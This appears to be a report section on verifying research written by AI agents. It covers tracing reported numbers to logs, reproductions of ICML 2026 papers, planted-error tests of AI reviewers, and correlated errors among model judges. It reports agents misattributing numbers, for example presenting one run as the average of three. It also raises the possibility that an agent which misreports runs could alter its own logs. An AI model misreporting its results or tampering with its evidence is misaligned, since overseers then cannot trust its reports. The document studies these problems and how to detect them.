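A reported number that the logs do not support is not necessarily fabricated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the other 211, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, but the agent may have computed them without saving them. After correction for how the sample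 was drawn, about 81% of unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place.

One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. A reported multiplier of 1.57 appeared in the files only as a step's duration in seconds.

A simple automatic check searches the files for each printed number. It accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because agents save so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better check, which works in four steps.

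1. It extracts a number from the paper along with the words around it, or the row, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to that number.
3. It scores how well the words match. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file path, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).
4. It repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly different, false values. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every false value.

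For example, if C has nine words, E has four and they share three, the two sets contain ten different words, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. In one real case, a paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

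The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 had the right source, a precision of 92%. Its recall was only about a third, and most of the numbers it did not certify also had the right source. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check the number, but it is not evidence against the producer.

A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. Of the numbers the researchers had kept out of any tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct. A laboratory could accept numbers that pass both checks and have people look at the rest.

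A judge that samples only a few numbers can also be misled. The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 about as highly on integrity as GPT-5.6-Sol, but the program certified 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers and 63% of those in GPT-5.6-Sol's. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reported its headline figures correctly and was less careful with the others, but have not tested this. They recommend that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from the result files, which would remove most of the misattribution they found.

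### Rerunning the papers of ICML 2026

Human researchers also leave incomplete records. In July 2026 SAI, a company that uses agents to review research, tried to reproduce all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, out of 23,918 submissions (the top 0.7%). The agents downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the papers. Only 104 of the papers had open code, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

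The accounts give different denominators for these numbers. 机器之心 counts 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. With either denominator, fewer than one paper in ten passed the 80% mark.

Many of the failures came from missing files or outdated software and do not show that a result was false. Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Other failures were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%, about eight times as high, which a reader could not have known from the text alone.

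The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, but 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each to reproduce. At those prices, it makes sense to have an agent read every paper's code and rerun only the experiments that an important decision depends on.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and alphaXiv organised a larger effort that ended on 2 August. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge assessed the 6,816 logbooks they produced. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and at least one was false or in dispute in 23%. In total, 266 papers reproduced fully.

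For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, so at least some of the failures must have come from the checkers. Hugging Face's published rules for the challenge let a participant replace a proprietary model with a similar open one and still count the attempt as a full reproduction, if the logbook explained the change. Smaller-scale experiments counted only as "toy" reproductions. An arbiter who receives a failed reproduction should therefore ask for the checker's run record as well as the producer's.

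### What a producer should have to deposit

In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, although the instructions had listed what to provide. A request is not enough, so whoever commissions the research should refuse to review a paper until the deposit is complete. O'Connell, in *ClaroAI-Bench*, a test of whether agents can reproduce biomedical papers, scores whether the data can be found, whether they are accessible, whether there is code, whether the computing environment can be rebuilt and whether the results match. A research agent can supply more than that:

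- **Plan.** A dated list of the intended runs and the main measure of success, saved before any results, with later changes added separately.
- **Code.** Every program, including those that clean data, grade answers and draw figures, and every prompt given to a model.
- **Data.** The raw data and a list of exclusions, or a way for the checker to get access if the data are confidential.
- **Environment.** Software versions, settings, random seeds and exact model names, with copies of the models where licences allow it.
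- **Results.** The output of each run in its own file, with labels that state the measure, the condition and the unit.
- **Logs.** Timed records of all runs, including those that failed or that the agent abandoned.
- **Number ledger.** A table that links every number in the paper to a file and a run.
- **Transcript.** The agent's actions and messages, so that a checker can see when it changed course.

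The software that runs the agent should write the logs to storage that the agent cannot alter. Otherwise, an agent that misreports a run could also change the evidence. The deposit also needs an index. The provenance program of Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran out of time on 15 submissions because their result files were so large. Before paying for a review, a laboratory can give the deposit to a fresh agent and ask it to reproduce one headline number without help. If the agent fails, the producer can fix the problem before anyone reviews the paper.

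### What a run record cannot show

A study can have a complete record and still be pointless. The Society's agents wrote 125 core studies on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The preprint compared these with 166 human-written papers from major conferences. Maier reports that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, against 20% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test setting that the agents had built, and offered no solution. To find that weakness, a checker needs to know what the field already understands and what it would be useful to learn, because tracing numbers will not reveal it.

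Records do not establish what a result means either. Of 552 abstracts in the Society that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. If an experiment estimates that a training method raises accuracy by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 5, the result is not significant, but it is compatible with a four-point improvement. A paper that concludes the method has no effect can be wrong even if every number in it traces to its run. The journal's reviewers flagged overstated claims in about three-quarters of submissions.

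Sometimes the evidence is in the log but the agent misreads it. Some agents in the Society plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on how often they could query a model, and presented the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A checker who only confirmed that the plot matched the log would have approved it. To catch the mistake, the checker had to ask what else could have produced the errors.

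## Testing a checker with planted errors before relying on it

Before relying on a checker, a laboratory can plant errors in papers, such as a misread plot or a number from the wrong run, and measure how often the checker catches them.

### How to run the test

1. List the types of error that the checker must catch, with levels of severity for each. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) and three levels. A subtle numerical error was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body of a paper. A clear one was a pair of swapped digits, and a blatant one was a set of percentages adding up to more than 100. The list should include omissions, since the seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were all deletions.
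2. Choose papers that are recent and, as far as anyone knows, sound. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, took papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. If a paper already has a serious mistake, a checker may report that mistake and lose marks for missing the planted one. If the paper is old, a model may have seen the original in training and notice the change from memory.
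3. Plant a few errors in each paper, and record the place, type and severity of each. Leave the evidence that exposes the error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gives the example of a paper whose abstract and results both report a 2.25-fold speed-up. If the tester changes the abstract to 2.5, the results must still give 2.25, or nobody could find the error from the text.
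4. Mix in clean copies, without telling the checker which they are. A clean copy can still contain natural errors, so someone has to judge each report on it.
5. Run the checker on every copy several times, with the model, prompt, tools and files that it will have in real use.
6. Match the reports to the planted errors. Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review gave both its location and what was wrong. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which planted errors in a paper written by agents, only required the checker to flag the right sentence. If a model does the matching, a person should judge a sample again. Alharbi did this for 63 verdicts and agreed with the model on 92.1%.
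7. Calculate recall for each type and severity, the number of false alarms per clean paper, and how often repeated runs find the same errors.

Clean copies are necessary because precision depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a checker finds 80% of errors and raises two false alarms per paper. With four planted errors in each paper, it files on average 3.2 correct reports and two false ones, so its precision is 62%. If only one paper in five contains an error in real use, it files on average 0.16 correct reports and two false ones per paper, and its precision falls to 7%. The number of false alarms per clean paper is therefore a better guide than precision to how much work the arbiter will have.

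The number of planted errors limits how precisely a test can measure recall. If a checker finds 80% of 45 planted errors of one type, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, since 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 45) ≈ 0.12. Very high recall takes more errors to establish. A checker that finds all of 50 planted errors might still miss 6% of such errors in general. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, a tester needs to plant about 300 errors and the checker must find them all, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

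### Low recall in 2025

The first large tests gave poor results. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 91 natural errors, rather than planted ones, in 83 papers from ten fields. They looked for errors in papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv and in comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published research. They kept an error only if the authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it within the paper. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

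OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The true precision could be higher, because Son and colleagues counted every report that did not match an acknowledged error as false. They considered this possibility and judged from case studies that the models were very unlikely to have found other real errors.

SPOT also shows why a tester should run a checker more than once. Son and colleagues ran each model eight times and calculated the share of errors that at least one of K runs would find. For o3, this share was 18.4% for one run and 37.8% for four. The four-run share would have stayed at 18.4% if o3 had found the same errors every time, and would have been about 56% (1 − 0.816⁴) if each run had had an independent 18.4% chance of finding each error. So o3 found some errors fairly reliably and others hardly ever, and a laboratory that ran it once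 would have missed about half of the errors it could find in four runs.

FLAWS, which followed later in 2025, used planted errors. Xi and colleagues had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, alter conference papers so that a central claim no longer held, and filtered out trivial changes. This produced 713 pairs of a paper and an error. The checker then had to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT 5, which did best, included the planted error in its first three passages in 19.2% of cases and in its first ten in 39.1%.

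### The CRED benchmark

Recall has risen a great deal since then, at least in one part of economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed to check the 1,000 papers that agents had written in their Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project. Each paper estimates the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a subsidy. Paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much, so they wanted to use an automated checker, but first had to find out whether it worked.

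Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott began with a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It lists the kinds of error that matter in a policy evaluation, and they revise it in numbered versions. The September 2026 results use version 0.92. They don't claim that the list is complete. Recall measured with CRED therefore covers only the kinds of error in the codebook, and a checker could score 100% and still miss every error of an unlisted kind.

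In one of their examples of what a checker should verify, a paper reports that it downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, ran a two-way fixed effects regression (which removes lasting differences between places and shocks that hit all places at once), and found an increase of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, and a checker can test whether the numbers are consistent from the text alone. A p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 15 / 2.33, or 6.4 points. If the table lists a standard error of 10, the p-value should be about 0.13, so at least one of the estimate, the standard error and the p-value is wrong.

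Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 configurations, meaning combinations of a model and its settings.

| When | Recall of the best checkers | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| About eighteen months before the report | About 30% | More than two in three |
| February 2026 | About 83% | One in six |
| July 2026 | 99% | One in a hundred |

The model that reached 99% was Codex 5.6 Sol. Costs fell at the same time. Besides the ninetyfold drop for 50% recall, the lowest price of 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. A checker with 20% recall misses four errors in five, but a laboratory can run many cheap ones. If ten such checkers missed errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the errors. Real checkers miss some of the same errors, so the gain is smaller. Even so, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups built largely from openly available models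 were very cost-effective.

The 99% figure comes from papers with a single planted error each. Recall drops when a paper contains more than one, as papers by agents often do. In *Into the Unknown*, the three most common faults alone occurred 243 times in the 114 papers that failed, an average of more than two per paper. The drop matters because small differences in recall compound over several errors. If a checker has an independent 99% chance of finding each of five errors, it finds all five in 95% of papers. At 83%, it finds all five in only 39%.

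Precision was measured on a different model, Codex 5.5 at a high setting, which had the best recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott chose it for that test. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises while finding 99% of errors. A laboratory needs both recall and precision for the same model at the same settings. The tests with two errors per paper cover 18 configurations and those with repeated runs cover ten, and both leave out some of the newest models.

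Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to use in deciding when a person can skip the review. A checker is well calibrated if about 90% of the reports it gives 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. An arbiter with a well-calibrated checker could accept the most confident reports without reading them and spend the time on doubtful ones.

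### Two audits from 2026

Two other audits from the second half of 2026 reported much lower figures. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers that had appeared on arXiv after the models' training data ended. They made one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper. Each altered copy contained one error of each type, apart from a few errors omitted from a paper that had too few equations.

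They compared a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report with a 978-line prompt containing detailed instructions for checking each type of claim. The table gives the share of planted errors that each checker found.

| Checker | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
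| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst of the three models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields. The long prompt reduced the gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, mainly by helping the weaker models. Length was not what mattered, since a concise version of the long prompt raised GPT-5.5 from 61.3% to 68.9% in astrophysics, though in machine learning the model scored 76.1% with it, lower than with the full version.

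Training a small model on reviews didn't help. One of the systems, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews for machine-learning conferences and found 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers.

Alharbi's August 2026 study tested two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on submissions to a machine-learning conference. He planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and checked that each was detectable. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, figures and references. Adding the instruction took almost no extra effort and nearly doubled the share of errors found, but the models still missed more than three in four.

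The models were also poor judges of quality. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected manuscripts an average of 3.4 out of ten and clearly accepted ones 6.8. Both models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they had only the text. Half of these reviews described figures that the model had not received. When the models were given the figures, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

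### Why the results diverge

Recall in these tests ranges from almost nothing to 99%, so it makes little sense to ask how well AI finds errors in general. The table also includes *SciReview*, for which experts planted consequential conceptual errors in research texts and left out any that a checker could catch by looking something up.

| Test | Errors | Highest recall | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
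| Son and colleagues (SPOT) | 91 natural | 21.1% | o3 |
| Xi and colleagues (FLAWS) | 713 planted | 39.1% within ten passages | GPT 5 |
| *SciReview* | Planted by experts | 62% | GPT-5.4 |
| Alharbi | 145 planted | 25% | Pixtral-Large, told to verify |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 planted | 70.6% in astrophysics, 81.1% in machine learning | Skepthical; GPT-5.5 with the long prompt |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (CRED) | One planted per paper | 99% | Codex 5.6 Sol |

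Differences between the models tested explain much of the spread in results. Alharbi's 2026 paper tested Pixtral-Large, which dates from November 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had already scored a recall of 0.4% on SPOT. His results are good evidence about those two models but not about the best models of 2026. Even Zubeldia and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote some of the papers in *Into the Unknown*.

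The prompt matters because reviewing a paper and looking for errors are different tasks. A reviewer comments on novelty, clarity and importance, and may never compare the abstract with the tables. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked to look for errors. A laboratory should therefore test a checker on the task it will be used for, whether that is reviewing papers or finding errors.

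Tools helped only when the prompt led the agent to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of their numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for the model alone. But it never downloaded a cited paper, although it had access to arXiv.

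Skepthical, the reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, always retrieves the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Claude Code found 26.7%. Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, and Skepthical's developers suggest that the models already knew that literature well enough. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, so its higher total in astrophysics does not show that its design is better. GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields.

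A checker's total score can change with the mix of error types alone. In four runs on SPOT, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs (37 errors) but none of the duplicated images (27 errors), while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images. o3 would therefore have looked strong on a benchmark made only of equations and scored zero on one made only of duplicated images. Similarly, Alharbi's models never detected a reversed trend, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" where the tables show an improvement, but Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims.

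The way a tester treats false alarms can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall on *SciReview*, 62%. When a single false alarm disqualified a run, its score dropped to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest of the three models in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, who measured recall and false alarms separately. On this evidence, a laboratory with plenty of time to check reports might prefer GPT-5.4, and one that has to act on them unchecked might prefer Gemini.

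False alarms were fairly rare in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues. For most systems, fewer than 10% of reports on clean copies were judged clearly false. But the rate was much higher for mathematics (30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning) than for general issues (3%), so an arbiter should expect to spend more time on mathematical reports. The audit used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge whether mathematical reports were false, so any mistakes in the module may overstate other systems' false-alarm rates and understate Skepthical's. Models also determined which planted errors each review had found, and people checked those results for only one paper.

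### Planted and natural errors

A planted error usually contradicts the rest of the paper, because the tester changes one sentence and leaves everything else alone. But an error that researchers make themselves often carries through the whole paper. If a script drops all rural counties by mistake, every table, figure and sentence will be based on the same wrong sample and agree with the others. Even a checker that is excellent at comparing the abstract with the tables will not find the error that way.

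A tester can plant an error in the code or the data, rerun the analysis and write the paper from the faulty results. The text is then consistent, and the error shows only in the files. This takes more work than editing a sentence in the paper, but it is the only way to test whether a checker uses the run record. It is also useful to plant errors that agents are known to make, such as a real number from another run, a planned experiment that never started, or a test answer that leaked into a program.

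The mix of planted errors also differs from the natural mix, which nobody knows exactly. Zubeldia and colleagues planted about the same number of each type, and Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics. Its recall was 46.7% for citations, 80.0% for numbers, 73.8% for mathematics and 82.2% for general issues. If 70% of a laboratory's errors were in citations and 10% were of each other type, the same rates would give an overall recall of 0.7 × 46.7 + 0.1 × (80.0 + 73.8 + 82.2), or about 56%. This is a good reason to publish recall by type, so that others can calculate overall recall for their own mix.

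A laboratory needs to look at real papers to learn its own mix of errors. In *ScientistCrew*, two people went through five finished papers line by line and named the errors that had survived every automatic check. *To Err Is Human* (2025) likewise combined a large automated search of published AI papers with human validation. Such reviews show which types of error belong on the list and how common they are, and they measure the checker's precision on the kind of paper it will be used on.

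Natural errors have their own disadvantages as test material. Somebody has to notice an error before it can enter a collection like SPOT, so the errors that are hardest to find are missing. This makes a checker's recall look better than it is. But errors that authors overlooked before posting or publishing a paper may be harder to find than average, which would make recall look worse than it is, and no one knows which effect is larger.

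A model may also have read the correction of the error it is asked to find. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* had three models check the main results of economics papers from 1992, 2018 and 2019. Its author had helped to correct or point out the errors in those papers, so he could judge the answers well. But the corrections came out in 2020, 2023 and 2025, so a correct answer might come from memory, and a tester would have to rule that out.

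The same problem will affect the planted-error benchmarks as they age. Xi and colleagues, Alharbi, and Zubeldia and colleagues have all published their planted errors, so others can repeat the tests, but later models may be trained on the answers. Companies also withdraw old models, so a laboratory cannot always keep the version it tested. Each time the model behind a checker changes, the laboratory should plant new errors in new papers and keep the answers private.

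## Choosing checkers that do not share the producer's blind spots

A test with planted errors measures a checker's recall on mistakes that a tester chose. In real use, the checker has to find the mistakes of a particular producer, often alongside other checkers. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that both the producer and the checker, or several checkers, tend to miss. It can make recall much lower than the test suggested, and it reduces the number of additional errors that a second or third checker finds.

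### Why models make the same mistakes

A misconception common in the text language models learn from can end up in all of them. Developers also train models in similar ways, for example by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Some train one model on another's outputs, which can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Every checker is also more likely to fail on hard problems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Random picking is a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But one model from Google and one from Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company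 had announced a connection. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes after allowing for agreement by chance. Nobody has established why. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), so a standard measure of similarity is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Two such models that matched on 91% of questions would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

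A model also tends to give higher marks to models that make mistakes like its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key, and each judge showed this tendency even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

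A checker can favor a similar model's work because both make some of the same mistakes, even when style plays no part. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, often most for those from the same company, because the key contained some of the same wrong answers. Hiding the producer's name from the checker would not remove this bias.

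### The cost of shared errors

Suppose that a producer gets 20% of the difficult steps in its studies wrong, and that a checker would accept a wrong version of 20% of those steps. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the steps. If their failures have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones, the share is

q² + ρq(1 − q),

where q is the failure rate of each. This follows from the definition of correlation, ρ = (share on which both fail − q²) / (q(1 − q)). At a correlation of 0.44, both fail on 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16, or about 11%, of the steps. The producer makes errors on 20% of the steps, so the checker now catches only 45% of them, compared with 80% if it were independent.

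The same formula applies to two checkers that each miss 20% of a producer's errors. Together they miss 4% if they are independent and 11% at a correlation of 0.44, so their combined recall falls from 96% to 89%. That seven-point loss compares with the 35 percentage points of recall that a checker loses in these examples by sharing errors with the producer. A laboratory that can use only one checker should therefore worry most about how closely that checker resembles the producer.

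When two checkers have different failure rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss an error is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. Accuracy often matters more. Two checkers with the 99% recall measured with CRED would both miss about 0.6% of errors even at a correlation of 0.56, while two independent checkers with 80% recall would both miss 4%.

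### The nine-judge study

The figure of nine judges worth about two votes, which Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If each vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent votes has variance v / m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If nine judges are worth two independent votes, then 1 + 8ρ = 4.5, so the correlation ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only 2.3 votes, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ.

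Kohli's judges came from seven families of models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

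The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The difficulty of the pairs, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only 7 to 14% of the shortfall. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

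*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs of responses. The table gives its results for several panels.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
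| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six of these stronger models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six stronger models with the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was also the most accurate. The formula for effective votes describes how much an average of votes varies but does not predict how often the majority is right. A laboratory should therefore use the number of effective votes to decide how much to trust a unanimous panel, rather than choose judges to maximise it.

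### How a pool of correlated checkers can find 93 errors in 100

Litvak reports a seemingly opposite result. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the errors, more than any other model or tool. All the general-purpose models together found 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Litvak concludes that models are only partly correlated in the errors they find, and that pooling them helps a great deal.

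His data also show that the systems' misses were strongly correlated. The eleven systems he lists had recall between 30% and 71%. If they had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all eleven, calculated from the product of their miss rates, would be about 0.015 out of 100. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

Adding a second checker can still catch many more errors when the correlation is well below 1. If the second checker also had 71% recall and its misses had a correlation of 0.44 with those of the first, together they would find 83% of the errors. Further checkers would add smaller amounts, until only the errors that all of them miss remained.

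The two studies also combine the models in different ways. Litvak counts an error as found if any system reports it, whereas a majority vote rejects a correct answer that only one judge gives. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured both methods on the same questions. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

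A laboratory should therefore pool its checkers' reports and test each reported error against the evidence. If it keeps only the errors that most checkers report, it discards those that only a few caught, which are the reason for using several checkers. But pooling also collects every checker's false alarms. The eleven systems wrote 3,641 comments, including duplicates, on ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were false.

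### Using another family of models

Adding a model from another company is cheap. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together cost about 50 cents per paper, but they also wrote about 107 comments on each one. An arbiter who spent five minutes on each comment would need almost nine hours per paper, or somewhat less if some were duplicates.

The evidence that models from different companies make different errors is weak. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs were all of models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the stronger models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40).

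Gorbett and colleagues examined 15 open models by reading their internal activity as well as their answers. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a pair is much more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

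Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation between their errors more. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a strong model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were wrong about 34% of the time, and the strong ones 11%. By the formula for unequal rates, a strong and a small model would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with about 5.5% for two strong models. The weaker judge's extra mistakes therefore cancel almost all the benefit of the lower correlation.

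A checker from a different model family than the producer is still worth having, because self-preference is strongest among similar models. MoltJournal, the preprint server for agents, draws its review panels from different families where possible, according to Torres. Rerunning the same model is a less reliable way to find more errors. Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, whereas four runs of o3 on SPOT found about twice as many as a single run.

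### Using other tools and information

A checker can also differ from the producer in how it reaches an answer. A model that recalculates a percentage with a script does not rely on whether the number looks right. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, giving Claude Opus 4.7 tools while keeping the same long prompt raised its recall of mathematical errors in astrophysics papers from 55% to 71%. Tools made no significant difference for machine learning papers, which had fewer equations and calculations to check.

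Making the checker read the cited papers works similarly, though it helped only in astrophysics. One likely reason is that general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Reading the cited papers should therefore help most in fields where models have less general knowledge.

Tools take computing time and setup work, and they do not make a checker fully independent. If a model gets a formula wrong, it can write a script that accurately implements the wrong calculation. A person should inspect a script that many later checks will use.

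Code, data and logs let the checker examine a study without relying on the producer's account of it. The text-only referees in the Society of AI Scientists lacked this evidence. It also makes sense to withhold the producer's reasoning at first, because a persuasive explanation may lead the checker to the same mistake, though none of these experiments tested this. The checker can start with the question and the data, choose its own analysis, and only then compare its result with the paper's. This requires at least one additional analysis, so a laboratory might reserve it for the main result. Assigning agents opposite sides also changes what they look for, though not what they learned in training.

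Gorbett and colleagues propose a cheaper test that needs no answer key. They ask two checkers separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test exposes those six shared errors. In the other four, both checkers reject the true statement, which looks the same as agreement on the truth. The test can therefore show that checkers share errors, but passing it is weak evidence that they don't.

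### A checklist for omissions

Litvak deleted from one of his papers the statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and the assurance that the researchers had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the most favourable. No system asked about the missing statements.

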